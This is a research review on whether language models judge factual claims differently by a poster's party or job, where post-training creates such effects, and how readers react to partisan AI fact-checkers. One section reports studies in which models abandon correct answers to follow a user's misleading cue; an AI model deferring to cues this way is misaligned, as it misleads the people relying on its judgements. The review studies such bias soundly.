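Few researchers have tested whether a speaker's party changes a language model's verdict on a factual claim. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) came close in a small side experiment in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*. They took 3,547 statements by Democrats and Republicans from the LIAR dataset, all of which PolitiFact had rated True or False, and asked older models to judge them with and without the speaker's real name and party.

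| Model | Accuracy, statement alone | With party | With name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.7% | 69.6% | 70.6% |
| Gemini | 62.2% | 62.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.5% | 59.7% | 62.3% |

The party label helped GPT-4 slightly and made GPT-3.5 worse. When GPT-3.5 saw the label, it accepted more false claims from both parties.

Jeoung and colleagues highlight Llama 2, whose accuracy on Democrats' statements rose from 48 to 74 per cent when the prompt included the speaker's party. But the model refused to answer almost all the prompts that included a party, so the 74 per cent is based on about 23 statements and provides very little evidence about bias. The experiment also didn't test Democrats' statements with a Republican label, and the published results give accuracy, not how often adding the party changed a verdict.

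Much of the research on party bias in language models changes whom a sentence is about rather than who says it. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of sentences that were identical except for the party or politician they described, and asked which was more logically plausible. The models matched positive descriptions with the Democratic Party 600 times and with the Republican Party 48 times. But "Democrats are honest" and "Republicans are honest" are different claims, so a model can rate them differently without reacting to a speaker. Having to choose one sentence can also turn a very slight preference into the same answer every time.

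*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) has a similar limit. It swapped politicians' names within sentences and found that models assigned more positive sentiment to left-leaning politicians and more negative sentiment to far-right ones. This bias could affect how a model fact-checks statements about these politicians, but the study doesn't show whether the model rates their own statements as true.

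A direct test may be under way. AlDahoul and Zaki cite a repository, created by Zhanar Lamasheva on October 5, 2026, that swaps the party labels on LIAR claims, but they report no results from it. In a secondary analysis, they tested the effect of party on open models and found small shifts that differed in direction between models. No published study appears to report how often swapping the party label changes the verdicts of the leading commercial models of late 2026 on factual claims.

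AlDahoul and Zaki limited their party test to 552 politically neutral claims so that neither label would clash with the content. This leaves out the contested subjects on which a party label might matter most. A fuller test would include claims about taxes, crime or immigration that politicians from either party could plausibly make. It would also compare how often the verdict changes when the party label changes with how often it changes when an identical prompt is repeated.

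## Where in training do models learn whom to doubt?

A language model's reaction to a speaker could come from pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and the result is called a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference tuning then teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and many developers finish with reinforcement learning. A developer's mix of data and stages is called a recipe. Some developers publish the model from each stage, so researchers can run the same test on every version to find out when a reaction appears.

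AlDahoul and Zaki compared base and post-trained versions of six families of open models. They mainly wanted to know whether a model doubts a claim more when the poster is a service worker or manual labourer than when the poster is an accountant, executive or physician.

### Measuring doubt

AlDahoul and Zaki took claims from LIAR-PLUS that PolitiFact had clearly rated as true or false, leaving out first-person claims. They invented social media accounts to post them. Each account had a random mix of age, gender, origin, education, job, followers and past record, plus trivia such as a star sign and a favourite colour. The main version of the profile was a short biography like those people write for themselves ("Line cook in Columbus"). A second version was a card with entries such as "Occupation: Service worker".

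Each prompt ended by asking whether the claim was true or false. Instead of collecting one-word answers, the researchers read the probabilities that the model gave to the next word:

*p* = P(False) / [P(False) + P(True)]

If the model gives "False" a probability of 0.36 and "True" 0.54, *p* is 0.4. This avoids the random variation that makes flip rates hard to interpret, and it can reveal a shift too small to change the verdict. The researchers put *p* on the same *z* scale that signal detection theory uses and compared the two kinds of job:

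job gap = *z*(*p* for lower-status jobs) − *z*(*p* for higher-status jobs)

A positive gap means more doubt about lower-status posters. When *p* is close to 0.5, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.4 percentage points. The effect of post-training is the final model's gap minus the base model's.

A model's job gap counted only if the model passed several checks. It had to put at least half of its probability on the words "True" and "False", and it had to rate false claims as more likely to be false than true when no account was shown. It also had to rate claims as less likely to be true when two of the poster's earlier posts had been rated false. A model unaffected by that record might show no job gap only because it isn't using the profile. Google's Gemma 3 27B failed this last check with the profile card.

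Training slightly changes a model's reaction to almost everything in a prompt, including details that can't affect whether a claim is true, such as star signs and favourite colours. AlDahoul and Zaki used these details to measure this drift, and counted a change in the job gap only if it was too large for drift and sampling error to explain.

### The same base model, two recipes

Only two models passed that test. Both were post-trained with Tülu-3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, or a recipe based on it.

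| Model | Post-training recipe | Change in job gap |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 32B | Based on Tülu-3 | +0.023 |
| Tülu-3 70B | Tülu-3 | +0.021 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Meta's | −0.002 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B | Their makers' own | +0.003 to +0.012, none significant |

The effect is small. A change of 0.023 would raise the probability of "False" from 50 to about 50.9 per cent.

The most informative comparison is between Tülu-3 70B and Meta's finished Llama model, which started from the same base model. One became more doubtful of lower-status posters and the other didn't, so the difference must come from post-training. OLMo-2 has a different base but shares post-training data with Tülu-3, and it changed in the same way as Tülu-3. Every model family also became better at telling true claims from false ones.

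The claim that *only* this recipe creates the effect is less certain. Two of the three families in the last row had estimates about half the size of Tülu-3's, and a larger experiment might show that a smaller effect is real. The result also depends on the format. With the profile card, the change was +0.032 in Tülu-3 70B but only +0.001 in OLMo-2 32B. OLMo-2 7B showed no reliable change.

AlDahoul and Zaki found the effect in OLMo-2 32B three times. The first run, on 1,000 claims, gave +0.043, and the second, on 792 new claims, gave +0.033. The third, shown in the table, reused both sets of claims with new profiles. The estimate fell each time, as often happens in follow-ups to a striking first result, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Medical expertise doesn't explain the effect, since the change was about the same when they compared lower-status posters with accountants, executives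 or physicians, and when they left out health claims.

### What changed inside the model

The researchers then examined the internals of OLMo-2 32B, using sets of accounts that differed only in the poster's job. One invented poster is 74, was born in India, lives in Minneapolis and went to Ohio State. Depending on the version, this person is a line cook, a warehouse lead, an accountant or a vice-president at a logistics company.

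As a language model processes a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's internal state, from which the model computes its answer. AlDahoul and Zaki recorded this state at the point where the answer begins. They subtracted the average state for higher-status jobs from the average state for lower-status jobs and called the result the status direction. It describes how the state changes, on average, when the job in the prompt changes from, say, accountant to line cook. They built a "false" direction in the same way from claims known to be false and claims known to be true.

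Post-training did not make the model represent the poster's job more strongly. Simple classifiers could identify the job from the model's internal state almost perfectly, both in the base model and after every later stage. They could identify the star sign just as well, so the presence of a detail in the internal state doesn't mean that it affects the answer. The status direction also stayed about the same length and pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity to the original of about 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

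To find out how the model used this information, the researchers steered it by adding the status direction to its internal state as it ran, then measured the change in *p*. The added direction made "False" less likely in the base model's deeper layers but more likely in the post-trained model.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Job gap in the answers | −0.009 | +0.014 |
| Effect of adding the status direction | −0.009 | +0.011 |

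Adding the direction therefore had nearly the same effect as rewriting the account with a different job, which suggests that most of the job's influence comes through this one direction. AlDahoul and Zaki propose removing the direction as the next test. If the job gap then disappeared, that would be stronger evidence.

Most of the reversal happened during supervised fine-tuning. The job gap went from −0.009 to +0.010 at that stage and was +0.014 in the final model. The steering effect was already positive after fine-tuning (+0.005) and roughly doubled over the later stages.

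The geometry explains only part of the new doubt. In the base model, the status direction pointed partly away from the "false" direction (a cosine of −0.24), which fits the model's slight leniency towards lower-status posters. After fine-tuning, that opposition disappeared. But a status direction unrelated to "false" should not push answers towards "False", so some of the new doubt must arise through another mechanism.

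The reversal first appeared in an exploratory run on 400 claims, but that run narrowly failed its planned test. At its best layer, the status direction stood out from random directions by 2.79 standard deviations, while the strongest random direction reached 2.81. In a second run on 400 new claims, with the layers, predictions and controls fixed in advance, every prediction held. In the final model, the status direction scored 3.32 against a threshold of 0.77 set by 40 random directions, and a star-sign direction had no unusual effect. Because the claims were new, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from one model and one position in the prompt.

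About 2 per cent of matched pairs received different true-or-false verdicts depending on the poster's job, both before and after training. In the base model, these differences favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 percentage points. In the final model the figure was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. Training therefore removed a slight leniency towards lower-status posters from the verdicts, and the suspicion appears only in the probabilities.

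### Looking for the cause in the training data

AlDahoul and Zaki searched the 866,138 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo-2 and found nothing that would obviously teach a model to doubt people in lower-status jobs, such as cooks. Lower-status jobs appear in 0.43 per cent of users' messages and professional jobs in 3.11 per cent. Claims attributed to someone with a named job are rare, and most of them are reading exercises. They then used the base model to look for sources in which users with lower-status jobs tended to get doubting replies, and found none. That method worked poorly on long conversations, so it could have missed some.

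The cause may be indirect, since a modest amount of training on one kind of text can change how a model judges another. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 7B on ordinary conversations plus 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether news texts came from a person or an AI. Its discernment (*d′*) on a separate set of newspaper texts reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 after the same training with random labels. Classifiers applied to the model's internal states did about equally well in both cases, so the correct labels had mainly taught the model to use information it already had. On short chat messages, the model trained with correct labels did worse than chance (−0.58), because the features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate the opposite in chats.

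Something similar could have happened with jobs. Laubrock counted 2,685 requests in the Tülu-3 data to judge a statement true or false, and training on these might have changed how the model weighs everything else in a prompt, including the poster's job. Nobody has tested this, but repeating the fine-tuning with and without the suspected conversations would settle the question.

Post-training may also change a model's representations, not just how the model uses them. Fine-tuning improved OLMo 2 7B's judgements of negated statements about geography, raising *d′* from 0.80 to 3.36. Classifiers could already read the right answer from the base model's internal state, but fine-tuning still changed how the model encoded the statements. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's representation of the statement into the base model at one middle layer, that alone produced 82 per cent of the improvement.

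### Party labels

AlDahoul and Zaki's secondary test of party labels used only politically neutral claims. Some accounts had the label "Proud Democrat", some had "Proud Republican" and others had no party label.

| Model | Base model | Effect of post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B | 0.064 towards doubting Republicans more |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Llama-3.1 70B | 0.021 towards doubting Republicans more |
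| OLMo-2 32B | OLMo-2 32B | 0.024 towards doubting Democrats more |

Job effects changed in the same way in the two models that shared a recipe, but party effects did so in the two that shared a base model. The researchers conclude that the direction of the party effect depends on the base model, not the recipe. The recipe may still affect its size, since Tülu-3's change was three times as large as Meta's. Tülu-3's change was about 2.5 percentage points near *p* = 0.5, which was larger than any of the job effects.

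These results are much weaker evidence than the results on jobs because they come from two base models and have no reported margins of error. The figures also measure only how far a model's judgements changed, so a model that moved 0.02 towards doubting Republicans might have begun by doubting Democrats and ended up neutral. Models in three families judged posts labelled Democrat false less often than unlabelled posts, but they may have been reacting to speakers volunteering their politics rather than to the party.

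Other research makes it plausible that party effects begin in pretraining. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predicted texts by different parties, in datasets covering 37 languages. The models predicted texts by far-right and nationalist parties less well than those by social democrats, and base models and their instruction-tuned versions gave very similar results. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training dataset they examined. The political positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' own (*r* = 0.88), and this was already true of most base models.

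Neither study tested a speaker cue. A model can assign low probability to a party's prose, or produce answers that oppose its policies, without rating a neutral fact as less credible when one of the party's supporters posts it. Post-training data was not politically balanced either. Ceron and colleagues found about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the fine-tuning data for OLMo-3, a later model in the OLMo series, compared with fewer than two in its pretraining data. Political documents of either kind were rarer in the fine-tuning data.

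### Seven commercial models

On October 10, 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki gave the 800 claims from their two steering experiments to seven commercial models, again changing only the job. Six of the models don't provide word probabilities, so the researchers asked those six to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each claim was to be false.

| Model | Extra doubt of lower-status posters, in rating points | 95% interval |
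|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 |

The seventh model, GPT-4o, does give probabilities, and its job gap was −0.024. No model was significantly more doubtful of lower-status posters. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less doubtful of them. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o may have been too, but their results were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing seven models.

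All the models used the account information, doubting a poster more when two of the poster's earlier posts had been rated false. The difference was 1.3 to 7 rating points in the six models above. In one-word verdicts, however, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely reacted even to this history, so their verdicts alone would have been poor evidence that they treat posters with different jobs equally.

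OLMo-2 32B's final job gap of +0.014 corresponds to only about half a percentage point, and Gemini's interval includes an effect of that size. The conditions also differed from normal use, since the models had no evidence to consult and did little or no reasoning before answering. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated more than two-thirds of the true claims false. Because the companies don't release the base models, outsiders can't tell whether post-training created Haiku's leniency, reduced it or left it unchanged.

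### Effects that turned out not to be real

Earlier stages of the project produced findings that AlDahoul and Zaki later had to withdraw, and they describe these as hazards for anyone doing similar work. The first came from a correction that seemed sensible. Post-training makes a model better at separating true claims from false ones, so its other reactions might grow in proportion. To allow for this, they multiplied the base model's gap by the improvement in discernment, *s*, before subtracting it:

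adjusted change = final gap − *s* × base gap

For OLMo-2 7B, *s* was about 2.5 and the adjusted change was +0.069, which looked like substantial new doubt of lower-status posters. The plain change was only +0.011. Together, these figures imply a job gap of about −0.039 before training and −0.028 after it, so the model favoured lower-status posters both times. The formula predicted that this leniency would grow to about −0.097, and the difference between the predicted and actual gaps appeared as new doubt. On new claims, the plain change was −0.007. The researchers now recommend reporting the plain change first.

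Drift during training could also have misled the researchers. In one case, training changed a model's reaction to a favourite-colour emoji by 0.029, more than the job effect in their main comparison. An audit that varied only jobs could not have shown that a change of this size can be meaningless.

Some models also produced believable numbers when the test wasn't working. Of the 11 models the researchers tried during the project, five failed a check. After post-training, Olmo-3.1 32B put at most 3 per cent of its probability on the words "True" and "False" combined, so any job gap would have described answers it almost never gives. Tülu-3 8B answered in the right format but could barely tell true claims from false ones.

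### Does post-training create a bias or bring it out?

A base model can look unbiased on a test suited to assistants merely because it fails the test. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B". In four of five families, the base model switched to the suggested wrong answer less than 4 per cent as often as the post-trained one. In OLMo-2 7B, the share of correct answers that cues overturned rose from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues concluded that post-training is largely responsible for these biases.

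Three months later, three of the same researchers qualified that conclusion. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) points out that most base models can hardly answer questions laid out as a chat, so they have few correct answers to abandon. When the questions were given as plain text, base models often followed the misleading cues, and post-training made four of six model families less likely to do so. The parts of the network behind this behaviour existed before post-training. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none containing misleading cues, was enough to make it follow such cues in a chat. This makes it more plausible that models' doubt of lower-status posters could also be a side effect of general training.

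Post-training also made a difference in the smaller Llama-3.1 8B. Meta's and Tülu-3's versions share a base model, but a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's version than in Tülu-3's.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) uses cues that are closer to a speaker cue. Its prompts attributed a suggested answer to sources including the user, a professor who specialises in the topic and a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Every base model already gave the professor more weight than the unreliable stranger. Post-training almost always preserved the ranking of sources but changed how far apart their weights were. OLMo-2, Qwen and Mistral came to give the professor much more weight, while the Llama models, including those trained with Tülu-3, stayed close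 to their base models.

The reversal AlDahoul and Zaki found doesn't contradict this. A professor's expertise is a strong and relevant cue, and a base model presumably learns from its training text that experts are often right. A cook's job is almost no evidence of whether a claim about slot machines is true. The base model's reaction to the cook's job was already close to zero, so a tiny change was enough to reverse it.

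Two studies of other judgements found much larger effects of post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven pairs of base and post-trained models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China, but the post-trained version favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, the answers moved in the direction associated with the maker's home country or region. This is suggestive, but with so few families it could be chance (p = 0.125). Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether post-training created a preference or made an existing one visible to their test.

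In hiring decisions, the effect appeared across training recipes. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten pairs of models and found that post-training increased the advantage given to female candidates by 396 per cent, the advantage given to Black candidates by 413 per cent and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 per cent. But the base models had hardly responded to anything in the applications, and post-training also raised the weight on qualifications by 235 to 352 per cent. Relative to qualifications, the disability penalty shrank. Whether post-training made these models more biased against disabled candidates therefore depends on whether we use plain or rescaled changes, the same choice that misled AlDahoul and Zaki.

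## How do AI fact-checkers treat partisan posts and partisan users?

Researchers usually test language models on isolated claims with invented speakers. On X, users ask chatbots about real posts that show the poster's name and account. These users also know which company made the chatbot and may have opinions about its politics. Party could therefore affect both how the chatbot judges a post and whether a reader believes the verdict.

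### Who asks, and about whose posts

Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, will usually answer publicly within about a minute. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar account. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analyses 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests made to the two accounts between February and September 2025. These were 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the accounts, and most concerned politics, economics or current events.

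The share depends on what counts as a request. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) puts it at 17.8 per cent of 169,137 Grok prompts from the spring of 2025, but its sample included other languages, and a language model classified what each user wanted.

People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties asked about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts. On Birdwatch, by contrast, volunteers mainly flagged posts from the other side. Republicans' posts may have reached more of the people who use these chatbots, so the pattern doesn't show that Republicans distrust their own party.

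Not every request for a fact-check is a sign of doubt. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and a language model classified about a quarter of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post, and others may be hoping for confirmation. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4 per cent of the posts true, so a request to check a post is little reason to think the post is false.

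### How far the verdicts can be trusted

Renault and colleagues found that both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. They also compared the chatbots with each other on posts that both had rated, and with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
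| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The two chatbots strongly disagreed 13.6 per cent of the time, with one calling a post true and the other false. They differed less sharply in the remaining third of cases.

In Wack and Warren's data, Grok called 40.0 per cent of posts true and 37.9 per cent false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0 per cent and declined to judge 2.1 per cent. Two chatbots giving verdicts at random in these proportions would agree on about 34 per cent of posts and contradict each other outright on about 30 per cent. Grok and Perplexity agreed only moderately more often than that (a kappa of about 0.28), but they contradicted each other outright less than half as often as chance would predict. The comparison is approximate, because the two studies cover different periods and may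 not have sorted the answers in the same way.

Much of the disagreement probably concerns posts that are partly true. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model recheck a sample of posts. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve, the model agreed with 84 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 per cent of its "false" ones. It rated as accurate 60 per cent of the posts on which Grok had given a mixed answer.

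The human fact-checkers' own disagreements limit how well any chatbot could score against them. On the original 100 posts, both chatbots fell significantly short of that limit, though versions of Grok that developers can access directly did not. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study with 188 posts and slightly fewer requests. In that version, Grok-3 nearly reached the limit, agreeing with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

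The chatbots still make errors on breaking news. In February 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began routinely asking Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was about to publish articles on, and found multiple errors. Some models misidentified pictures and footage as coming from Iran or Israel.

### What hiding the account would add

Like PolitiFact's rating gap, this gap has several possible causes and doesn't show that the chatbots reacted to party. Some explanations are less likely because both chatbots produced the gap. Grok's verdicts differed between the parties in the same direction as Perplexity's, even though Musk has complained of left-wing bias in AI and the people who asked Grok leaned Republican. A bias peculiar to one company wouldn't explain this, nor would unfair choices of posts by one party's users. But the two models could have learned the same bias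 from similar training text, and users of both parties could have picked the Republican posts that looked most dubious.

The chatbots' verdicts may not be independent of professional fact-checkers' either. If a chatbot searches the web and finds PolitiFact's article on a claim, it may repeat PolitiFact's rating. Readers often can't tell whether this has happened, because only 30 per cent of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link.

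To measure how the account affects a chatbot's judgements, researchers could give the chatbot the same posts twice, once with the author's name, handle and profile and once without them. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | Account shown | Account hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans' posts rated inaccurate | 50% | 46% |
| Democrats' posts rated inaccurate | 35% | 37% |
| Rating gap | 15 points | 9 points |

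Information about the account would then explain six of the 15 points. The other nine would come from what the posts say, including any reaction to partisan language, and from which posts users asked about. To separate these two causes, researchers would again need randomly chosen posts and human checkers who didn't know the source.

Hiding the account removes the author's party along with other details, such as whether the author is a doctor or a comedian and how many followers they have. To isolate the effect of party, researchers would have to keep the rest of the profile and change only the party label, as AlDahoul and Zaki did with their invented accounts. They would also need to use the same saved search results for every version, because a chatbot with web access could search for the post's exact words and find out who wrote it.

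### Real and perceived politics of the chatbots

Politicians have given people reasons to distrust AI fact-checkers before they read the answers. In December 2026, *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) criticised US Vice-President JD Vance for saying that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. President Trump has often called AI "woke", and prominent Democrats have warned that models can reproduce racial and gender biases.

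A chatbot's reputation may not predict how it judges claims. PsyPost's *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* describes a test in which Grok's judgements of contested claims resembled those of other leading models. Grok and ChatGPT both rejected the claim that Trump is truthful, and Grok affirmed that people are changing the climate. One researcher said they hadn't expected Grok to be so definite, given Musk's messaging.

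Chatbots that agree about facts can still differ in their political recommendations. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo published a test of Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on nearly 500 races in that year's midterm elections. The researchers asked each model whom to vote for and told it to name one candidate. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Grok chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer service and a prompt that demanded a choice, whereas the ordinary ChatGPT app declined to recommend anyone.

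Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on what it found online. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), it drew partly on conservative sources, and without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. If it uses the same sources to check facts, its verdicts could be biased too, but Convovo didn't test that. The fact-checking results on partisan posts and partisan users all come from earlier models.

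### Corrections from the other side

Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment to test whether it matters which chatbot wrote a fact-check. They showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. Participants' beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. When the researchers disclosed which model had written a check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Grok's association with Musk is a plausible reason. Both parties' beliefs may still have become more accurate, with one party's improving more than the other's.

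Other experiments suggest that partisans accept many corrections from sources we might expect them to reject. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) invented two human fact-checkers with open political leanings. They told one group of their 216 American participants that a "Blue Fact-Checker" leaned liberal and often rated conservative politicians' statements false. A second group read the reverse about a "Red Fact-Checker", and a third saw no fact-checks. All participants rated the accuracy of six real and six fake headlines from 1 to 7. The two fact-checkers put identical warnings on the fake ones.

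| Fake headlines | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from own side | Fact-checker from other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.31 | 2.34 | 2.31 |
| Suited the participant's politics | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Went against the participant's politics | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

Both fact-checkers greatly reduced belief in fake news that people wanted to believe. For fake news that people already doubted, only the other side's fact-checker significantly reduced belief. When Lee and colleagues looked at liberals and conservatives separately, they found this second effect only among conservatives, whose ratings of pro-liberal fake news fell from 2.45 to 1.73 when the Blue Fact-Checker debunked it. That fact-checker may have been more believable because it was debunking news that favored its own side.

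The labels may have become less convincing as the experiment went on. Each fact-checker correctly flagged three pro-liberal and three pro-conservative stories, so participants who had read that it was biased then saw it treat both sides equally.

### Chatbots with a political slant

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and told one to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones. Each could search only news sites on its own side, although both had to cite fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible. The researchers didn't tell participants which way the chatbots leaned but did name some of their sources, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one.

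Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot and then rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
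| True headline, chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People's ratings moved towards the chatbot's verdict whether it was right or wrong. A mistaken "false" reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct "true" raised it. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change might have happened anyway, but that can't explain why trust in true headlines rose after a "true" verdict and fell after a "false" one.

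The chatbot's politics mattered much less than its verdict. To measure political distance, the researchers took the difference between where participants placed themselves and where they placed the chatbot on a seven-point scale. They calculated the distance from each headline in a similar way. In the first study, the two distances together affected how much a chatbot raised trust in true headlines:

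effect of one more step from the chatbot = 0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

For a headline four steps from the reader's politics, each further step between reader and chatbot reduces the gain in trust by about 0.1 points. For a headline that matches the reader's politics, the formula predicts a slightly larger gain from a more distant chatbot, but the difference was not reliable in a direct comparison. For distant headlines, the significant difference was between chatbots that seemed far from the reader's politics and those that seemed moderately far, so the relationship may not be linear. The pattern did not appear for false headlines. It was also absent from the second study, probably because most people had chosen a chatbot close to their own views.

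In an earlier study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), participants who saw screenshots of ChatGPT's fact-checks did not become significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. He, Horne and Nevo point out that ChatGPT had called only 15 per cent of the true headlines true. It also couldn't search the web in real time, and participants couldn't ask it questions. A source's accuracy may therefore do more to help readers than its political neutrality.

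### Warning people about bias

Telling people that a chatbot is biased against their party weakens its corrections. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1). Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to persuade participants of the economists' view over three rounds, without making up evidence.

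Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and a quarter read that AI systems can be biased, without being told in which direction. Another quarter read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party's outlook. The rest read the same warning about training data, along with facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans in this group read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Trump's inauguration and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

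| Message | Average fall in belief, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Loss of effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with the facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The warning that gave no direction made no significant difference. The strongest warning reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken belief from 34 to 22 per cent. Its effect was somewhat larger among Democrats than Republicans, but the difference could easily be chance.

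These percentages may understate how much the warnings weakened ChatGPT's effect. The researchers selected people who had expressed a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a more moderate answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounted for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, ChatGPT's own effect would be 1.00 points without a warning and 0.66 with the strongest warning, a reduction of 34 per cent.

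People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest or dismissing what ChatGPT said. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning. It also fits that the warnings weakened corrections whether or not the mistaken belief matched the participant's party line. Under Young and de‐Wit's Bias-and-Expertise Model, the match should matter, and a Republican who supports rent control should be especially impressed when a supposedly left-wing chatbot argues against it.

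### When perceived bias matters

These experiments conflict less than they seem to. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT kept 72 per cent of its usual effect even after the strongest warning. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, warnings reduced belief in congenial fake news by 1.60 points when they came from a participant's own side and by 1.43 points, or 11 per cent less, when they came from the other side. With about 70 people in each of these groups, Lee and colleagues could easily have missed a 28 per cent loss like DiGiuseppe and Robison's.

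The tasks also differed. Lee's participants judged news headlines, which they could reject without giving up a settled opinion, and each fake headline came with a specific refutation. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment had to give up something they already believed about the economy, under pressure from a program instructed to persuade them. They had also just read a reason to think the program was biased against them. Perceived bias seems likely to matter more when the source is openly hostile, when people already hold the belief being challenged, or when the argument is about policy, but nobody has varied these conditions separately.

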